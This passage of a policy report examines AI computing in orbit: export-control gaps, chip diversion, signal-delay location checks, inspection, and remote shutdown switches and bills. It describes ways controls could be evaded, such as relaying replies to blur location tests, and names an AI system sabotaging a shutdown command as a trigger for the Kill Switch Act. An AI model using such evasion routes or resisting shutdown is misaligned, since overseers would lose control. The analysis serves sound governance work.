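The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand unless the buyer is American. SpaceX would therefore need a licence to ship 72 Rubin GPUs to a Brazilian customer in São Paulo, but apparently not to launch them and then sell that customer the satellite. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates, where exports to all but some preapproved companies need a licence, could use the same route.

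This gap is narrower in practice, because the new owner needs software to control the satellite and instructions for using it. Sending those to Brazil is an ordinary export that may need its own licence. If the Brazilian owner later sold the satellite to a Chinese company, a parallel clause on reexports would apply. But a Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese company would be harder to classify, because the clause refers to people "in" D:5 countries or their nationals and doesn't mention parent companies.

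Renting could also amount to a transfer of control. A customer who sends prompts doesn't control the spacecraft, but one who leases the whole satellite for its working life and decides where it points and when it shuts down might well. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by specifying how much control counts as a transfer.

### A chip that reaches a Chinese satellite through a third country

In this case, the law is strict but hard to enforce. A company in Germany can lawfully buy H100s, and the chips stay under US rules. The table shows four ways one of them could end up on a Chinese satellite.

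| What the German company does | How US rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Ships the chip to a satellite builder in China | A reexport to China, which needs a licence |
| Puts the chip in its own satellite and ships that to China for launch | Also a reexport to China, because building the chip into a satellite doesn't free it from control |
| Builds a satellite for a Chinese company and launches it from French Guiana | Probably needs a licence, because the chip is for a company with headquarters in China |
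| Launches its own satellite, then sells it to a Chinese company in orbit | Probably a reexport through the change of ownership, if US rules apply to the German satellite as a whole |

The launch exemption doesn't help in any of these cases, because the problem is the delivery or the buyer. The 12-million-TPP limit doesn't help either, because it is for remote access. Even a single H100 shipped to China needs a licence.

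The small number of chips makes the rule hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, enough to match ADA Space's Libra, would fit in two ordinary servers. Smugglers allegedly work on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia products, for more than a year on suspicion of moving chips to China. Officials who suspect a data centre in Singapore can ask to see its chips, but they can't do that with a satellite.

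### Why use matters more than location

A company that wants to train a model needs the finished parameters, but it doesn't need to own the chips or have them nearby. Renting 750 H100s, the most that the November rule allows without a licence, gives it about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second at 40% of nominal speed. At that rate, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just under thirteen months. If it rented that many from each of two unconnected providers, it could train two such models in the same time.

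Location is an even poorer guide to who is using a satellite. AI1 would pass over or near China several times a day whoever was using it, and a Chinese customer could use it through Starlink while it was over Kansas. Whether the United States can control such use depends mainly on whether Congress gives BIS power over access itself.

Four bills bear on the question, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

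| Bill | What it would do | Effect in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce regulate remote access to chips much as it regulates shipments | Probably the largest, because a licence could depend on the customer instead of on an export |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Small, because reporting is voluntary |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Depends on whether tracking works for satellites |
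| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules | Indirect |

The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in January and has been waiting in the Senate. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal action. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

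Of the proposals, the Chip Security Act has the clearest opponent, the Semiconductor Industry Association. SIA (2026) objects to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argues that they could undermine trust in American chips. The objection is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia has announced that it will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology. Several lawmakers want to attach the proposals to the annual defence bill, which would give them a better chance of passing than on their own.

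### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification means a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip is no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 km per second. A server in Singapore that gets a reply in 5 milliseconds knows that the chip is within 750 km. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because that would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip can always delay its answer but never send it faster than light, so the test can show that a chip is near and can't show that it is far away.

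A signal takes at least 3.7 milliseconds to reach a satellite 550 km overhead and return. That delay alone proves little about where a chip is, since one in the building next door could be set to reply just as late.

A published orbit makes the test much stronger because the expected delay can be calculated in advance for every second of a pass. The delay should start at about 18 milliseconds when the satellite is on the horizon, 2,700 km away, fall to 3.7 milliseconds if it passes directly overhead and rise again, all in about twelve minutes. A chip on the ground could imitate that curve for one station, but only from within about 370 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. About twelve minutes later, the satellite passes over another station 5,000 km along its track, and the same chip would be too far away to imitate the curve there.

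The test can also catch a satellite that carries no chip and passes the question to a computer on the ground below. The signal would then cover the 550 km four times instead of twice, so the reply would take at least 7.3 milliseconds. The test works only if the chip signs quickly and at a known speed, because every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km to the possible distance.

Relaying through other satellites removes most of this precision. If AI1 answers over a 5,000 km route through Starlink, the reply takes at least 33 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 5,000 km of the station. For a station in Singapore, that range includes Beijing. Each satellite along the way adds a processing delay, which loosens the limit further.

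A neighbouring satellite could do the timing instead, since the distance between two satellites can be calculated from their published orbits. At 1,000 km, a signal's round trip takes 6.7 milliseconds. But in Starmind's case that neighbour would belong to SpaceX, so a regulator would have to trust the company it was checking or use someone else's satellite. Using AI1's backup radio would be simpler because it can reach the ground directly, and a few licensed stations on different continents would be enough for an occasional test.

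Such tests would be most useful against diversion. If a chip sold to a data centre in Frankfurt ended up on a Chinese satellite, it would respond late to the server in Frankfurt or not at all. The tests would not stop the customer in Shanghai from renting an American satellite, because every chip on it would be where SpaceX said it was.

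## Finding, inspecting and shutting down computing in orbit

A location test can show that a chip is where its owner claims, but a government may also want to know how much computing power a satellite has, inspect it and, in an emergency, turn it off. A government can do all of this with data centres on the ground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which large data centres would be found through satellite photographs and their power use, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Inspectors would then visit, and records of chip sales would give some assurance that no government was running a secret project. Sales records work just as well for chips that end up in orbit, but most of the other methods have to change.

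### What a satellite's size reveals

Satellites are harder to hide than buildings because radars and telescopes track nearly every sizeable object in low orbit, and much of the data is public. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, counts 16,946 payloads among 44,964 catalogued objects. He compared two sets of public orbital data from March 2026, ten days apart, and identified 7,852 Starlink satellites that were holding their positions and 1,832 that were probably on their way to or from them.

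Orbital data doesn't show what a satellite does, but the size of its solar array limits its power. Sunlight delivers 1,361 W per square metre, so an array that supplies AI1's 210 kW with 25%-efficient cells needs at least

210,000 / (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 620 square metres

At SpaceX's own rating of 250 W per square metre, the solar array's area is 840 square metres. An observer who measured that area but didn't know the cell type would have to allow for efficiencies between a sixth and a third, giving a power output of 190 to 380 kW. AI1's computing load is about 2.4 kW per GPU, so a satellite with an array that size could run at most about 160 such GPUs.

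This kind of estimate gives the most computing a satellite could do. A broadband satellite with a large array might also carry a few accelerators, and nobody could tell from its size.

A satellite's radiator cools when its chips stop running, so an infrared telescope could detect whether they are in use. The satellite's total heat output stays about the same, because power the chips don't use stays in the solar panels as heat. But the radiator has to stay edge-on to the Sun while the panels face the Sun, so a telescope at the right angle could see the radiator with almost none of the panels in view.

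Even knowing how much power a satellite uses would not reveal who is using its chips or for what, since a chatbot and a training run can draw the same power. A power meter on the ground has the same limitation. The best outward clue is how close together the satellites fly. Satellites that stay within a few hundred metres of each other, as in Google's design, are probably there to train a model together, because few other jobs need the fast links that this spacing allows.

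### What an inspector could record before launch

A National Law Review article argues that AI rules assume regulators can audit a system, and that this assumption fails in orbit because nobody can examine the hardware or confirm on site that an operator has deleted data when the law requires it. The article suggests certifying systems before launch, reporting incidents and using remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant checker proof of what software it is running.

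The satellites do pass through very few places on their way up. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take about 140 Starship flights, so inspectors at one or two launch sites could see all of it. They could record:

- the number, type and serial numbers of the accelerators, to compare with the manufacturer's sales records
- the public half of each chip's secret key, so that they can check its signed messages later
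- the speed of the laser terminals, which limits how large a job the satellites can share
- the area of the solar array and radiator
- whether a command to shut down the accelerators works, by sending one

Once a satellite is in orbit, nobody can add chips or tamper with them by hand, so an inspector's list of its hardware stays correct, apart from failures, until the satellite burns up. On the ground, the list goes out of date as soon as a technician changes the hardware. Forethought also notes that orbital data centres may be better protected against data theft.

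The operator can replace a satellite's software after launch by uploading a new version. A regulator can check for such changes through remote attestation, in which the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, signs the fingerprint with a secret key and sends it to the ground. The regulator compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A match can confirm that the operator hasn't removed a usage limit or a reporting function. Attestation doesn't identify the customer, and it fails if someone steals the key or finds a flaw in the approved software.

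### Looking for nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no procedure for checking compliance, partly because the governments that negotiated it in the 1960s didn't want inspectors near their spy satellites. Huber works out how to check all 7,852 steadily operating Starlink satellites for a hidden warhead.

An inspecting satellite would approach to within 1.8 km of the target and fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at it for up to about six minutes. The photons would split some of the uranium or plutonium nuclei in any warhead on board, and the inspector would detect the neutrons released. The beam would give the target less than 1% of the radiation it receives naturally in five years. In Huber's simulations, 69 inspectors could cover the whole constellation in five years, with a 90% chance of recognising any warhead they examined.

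The beam would be useless for finding AI chips, which contain no nuclear fuel. But an inspector at that distance could photograph the solar array and measure the radiator's temperature. Huber's sampling formula also carries over. If inspectors check a fraction f of the satellites and recognise a violation with probability κ, someone who hides D violations gets caught with a probability of about

1 − (1 − κf)ᴰ

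If five warheads are hidden and inspectors check a tenth of the fleet, the chance of discovery is 37%. Sampling works better for computing, because a single warhead is dangerous while a large amount of computing takes many satellites. If a company put undeclared chips on 100 satellites and inspectors could recognise them 90% of the time, checking 1% of the fleet would have a 60% chance of catching it. Checking 10% would make discovery almost certain. The same calculation applies to inspections at the launch site, which would be far cheaper.

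Huber recommends ground inspection for many satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, which are favoured for data centres. An inspector satellite saves fuel by waiting at a slightly different height while the Earth's bulge turns its orbit into line with the next target's. But all sun-synchronous orbits turn at the same rate, so waiting never brings two of them into line. One group of 61 such satellites needed five inspectors, while a single inspector typically handled 141 targets elsewhere. Dawn-dusk data centres should be easier to inspect, because their orbits all lie near the line between day and night and inspectors could visit many without changing plane.

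None of this works without an agreement, since a satellite can move away from an approaching inspector. Huber thinks a treaty would need a yearly quota of inspections, advance notice, a period in which the target holds its orbit, and rules for breaking off an approach. The prospects are poor, because Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. Inspecting satellites on the ground may be easier to accept than it once was, as spy satellites now fly on about 5% of launches, down from 40% in the year before that treaty opened for signature.

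### Orders, licences and ground stations

The simplest way to stop a computer in orbit is to order its owner to turn it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, because the government thought their safeguards against cyberattacks were inadequate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complains in an opinion article that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. But officials did not need to enter a data centre, and the order would have worked equally well if the models had been running on satellites.

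JURIST's claim that orbital computing is "immune to the 'kill-switches' of sovereign states" is therefore too strong. States would have trouble shutting it down only if a company refused to obey or lost control of its satellites.

Withdrawing the FCC licence would be a poor way to shut down Starmind's computing, because it would silence only the backup radio. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* describes this radio as a link for emergency telemetry (status reports), tracking and commands. SpaceX would lose its emergency means of reaching a satellite while the chips kept running. Refusing new launches would work, but slowly. If the satellites last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth of the original fleet would retire each year.

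Cutting the links to the ground would end a chatbot service at once, but not necessarily a training run or the work of AI agents that need no instructions from the ground. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that ground stations give governments lasting leverage, because an operator can use a backup site or build another. To cut off Starmind, governments would have to block Starlink, which belongs to the same company.

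On the ground, a government could send police or soldiers to cut the power if a company ignored its orders. Leicht argues that in orbit it would be left with two bad choices, shooting down its own country's satellites or hoping that the company still cared about court orders.

### Building in a switch before launch

Leicht concludes that governments should not allow large amounts of computing into orbit unless companies install a reliable system for remote oversight and shutdown before launch. He suggests that the most cautious version would be a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run. Without one, a group of satellites that cut off communication could go on computing.

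In one possible design for such a switch, each chip would carry the public key of an authority on the ground. The authority would regularly send a signed permission with an expiry time, and the chip would check the signature against the key. When the permission expired, the chip would stop until it received a new one. Chips on a satellite that had lost contact with the ground would therefore stop without a shutdown command.

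The longer a permission lasts, the more computing satellites can do after losing contact. A gigawatt of satellites, about 5,700 of them, would do about 10²⁶ operations a day if each ran at 40% of the speed of one modern rack. That is ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties, though slow links between the satellites would make it hard to use all of it on one model. With hourly permissions, the fleet could do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations after losing contact. Satellites in constant laser contact could renew every hour, but one that relied on a few passes over ground stations would need permissions that lasted much of a day.

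The switch would create new risks. An attacker could jam the permissions to shut down a healthy data centre, or steal the signing key to keep a forbidden one running. The switch should stop only the AI accelerators. If it also disabled the flight computer, the satellite could no longer steer around others, and shutting down a constellation would create thousands of drifting obstacles.

The chip industry's objection to untested mechanisms applies more strongly in orbit, where a switch that failed in the off position would make the whole satellite useless.

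### Who would control the switch

Leicht worries about the fine-tuned remote oversight he proposes, which he calls "tremendously power-concentrating." He wants governments to decide in advance who may use it, so that nobody improvises it in a crisis and hands it to a president with no limits on his power.

Splitting the key among several bodies is one possible protection. For example, a court, a regulator and three allied governments could each hold a part, and any three of the five could renew the permissions. No single body could then shut the satellites down, but any three could do so by refusing to renew. If renewal required all five, any one of them could shut down the whole fleet.

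Leicht expects that moving computing to orbit would shift power even without a switch. California can regulate AI companies because they work there, and New York and the EU can because they control access to important markets. A county can delay a data centre on its land, and residents can protest against it. He argues that if the computers were in orbit, much of this influence would pass to the FCC, the Federal Aviation Administration and the authorities around a few launch sites. SpaceX's launch site in Texas is in Starbase, a town of about 500 residents whose mayor is a SpaceX executive.

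Countries that now host American data centres in return for access to AI would also lose bargaining power. Leicht suggests that some could build launch sites instead, and names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as well placed for launches to sun-synchronous orbits. His argument is weaker for laws that protect users, because the EU can regulate a chatbot sold in Germany wherever the computers running it are.

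SpaceX, which owns the rockets, the Starlink network and xAI, would hold much of the remaining power. Forethought sees a risk of concentrated power because Starship is the only rocket near the price and flight rate that large-scale orbital computing needs, and it judges Starship's competitors to be several years behind. In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the US think tank the Brookings Institution, Tokos (2026) notes that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already depend on SpaceX for launches. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX that touches on orbital data centres, and Google was in talks with SpaceX in June.

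If one company runs the rockets, the network and the computers, a regulator could stop them all with a single order. But governments can also come to depend on that company. Huber recounts that during the war in Ukraine, Starlink's operator limited the Ukrainian military's offensive use of the network on its own authority, and the Pentagon later bought the service under contract.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

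The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, is a weaker version of what Leicht wants. Lieu introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown command or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also order milder steps, such as slowing a model down. A company could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime.

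The bill doesn't mention satellites, but its duties apply to the company that operates the model, wherever the chips are. Once a company confirmed that it had complied, the department would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Inspectors can't visit a satellite, so the department would have to rely on data from the company unless the chips could independently attest to their state.

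The government would rely on the company to carry out a shutdown. A company that ignored an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That would hurt most companies but might not deter one that believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI.

The bill applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that outsiders can use and that earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a company that trained a model in orbit and kept it to itself, and neither would most foreign laws. The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face that prompted it, either. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

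Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. His first objection is a reason to prefer an automatic mechanism for satellites, because an order has further to travel to reach them.

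As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce it in a House that his party will control, and where he will chair the Democratic caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate, and lists Musk, Starlink and the FCC among the subjects on which lawmakers have promised oversight.

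Even then, passage is far from certain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, and he could veto a bill. In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a separate proposal that would leave the switch with the companies, but failed to get it. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement could cover even medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

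### Whether it is too early

Tokos has the opposite concern, that policymakers and investors may take orbital data centres too seriously. She calls their feasibility unproven and warns that SpaceX can use their promise to justify a high share price and put rivals at a disadvantage. US regulation is split between the FCC, the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies, and she wants them to form a task force to examine claims about orbital data centres, competition and environmental effects together.

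Her technical case is weaker than her case about regulators. She cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiator, or about 200,000 square metres, but doesn't give the data centre's power. By Turyshev's figures, that area would serve about 80 MW of computing, the load of more than 450 AI1 satellites, so the radiator is enormous because the data centre is. But she has a point that US agencies lack the coordination to assess such claims rigorously. The Government Accountability Office named heat as a major challenge in April, IBTimes UK reported, but the office doesn't decide on licences. The FCC does, and it declined to consider cooling or economics.

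Leicht wants decisions now because companies are already designing the chips and launch sites. He accepts that the technology may fail, but assumes in his argument that it won't. Forethought forecasts that no meaningful share of AI computing will be in orbit before 2030, which might be a reason to wait.

Delaying a rule would do less harm than it might seem, because the satellites have short lives. If SpaceX launched AI1 satellites without a shutdown switch until 2030 and then had to include one, nearly all of the older satellites would be gone by 2035. The greater risk is a sudden increase in launches before the rule exists. A rule could therefore take effect once an operator's fleet passed a certain total power, and exempt experiments such as Starcloud-1. Designing and testing the switch would still have to start well before then.

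### Anti-satellite weapons and war

The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, most recently Russia in November 2021. Huber calls large constellations virtually immune to missiles launched from the ground, because the rest keep working when some satellites are lost. Disabling half a gigawatt of computing in orbit would take more than 2,800 successful hits. A tight formation like Google's would be an exception, because debris from one satellite could hit its neighbours a few hundred metres away.

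A nuclear explosion in space would reach about a fifth of the low-orbit region at once, and the electrons it left trapped around the Earth could damage satellites for months or years. A US test at an altitude of 400 km in 1962 damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit or launched in the following weeks. An explosion aimed at one target would also affect the attacker's own satellites and everyone else's.

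Leicht nonetheless makes a cautious case for building more ground-based anti-satellite weapons. He fears that a country could use computers in orbit to pursue an AI that rapidly improves itself, and that rivals could deter this only if they could destroy those computers. Debris would make the threat more effective, because a chain reaction of collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, would do the most harm to the country with the most satellites.

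Attacking satellites to stop a dangerous training run depends on rivals recognising the run in time, which they couldn't do from a satellite's size or heat. A mistaken attack would be hard to contain and could leave low orbit unusable for everyone. Leicht concedes that the weapons are imprecise and risk escalation, and that building them in large numbers could make satellites so hard to insure that orbital computing never becomes practical. Remote shutdown seems a far better first defence, though a rival government would have to trust whoever held the key.

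It is also unclear when an enemy could lawfully attack an orbital data centre in wartime. Under the general law of armed conflict, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, but the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. One satellite could serve a hospital and a military targeting system at the same time, and if its operator encrypted the jobs, an enemy couldn't tell them apart. Russia has told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation."

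During the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says an attack in orbit could threaten unrelated satellites for years, including those used for weather forecasts and disaster response. It wants governments to clarify the wartime status of orbital data centres before companies deploy them, and to treat purely civilian ones differently from those that support targeting. It also calls for stronger accountability for debris and mandatory protection against cyberattacks.

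Its last proposal is to set up crisis channels between governments, cloud providers and satellite operators, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Malfunctions would be frequent. If 1% of a million satellites failed each year, about 27 would fail every day.
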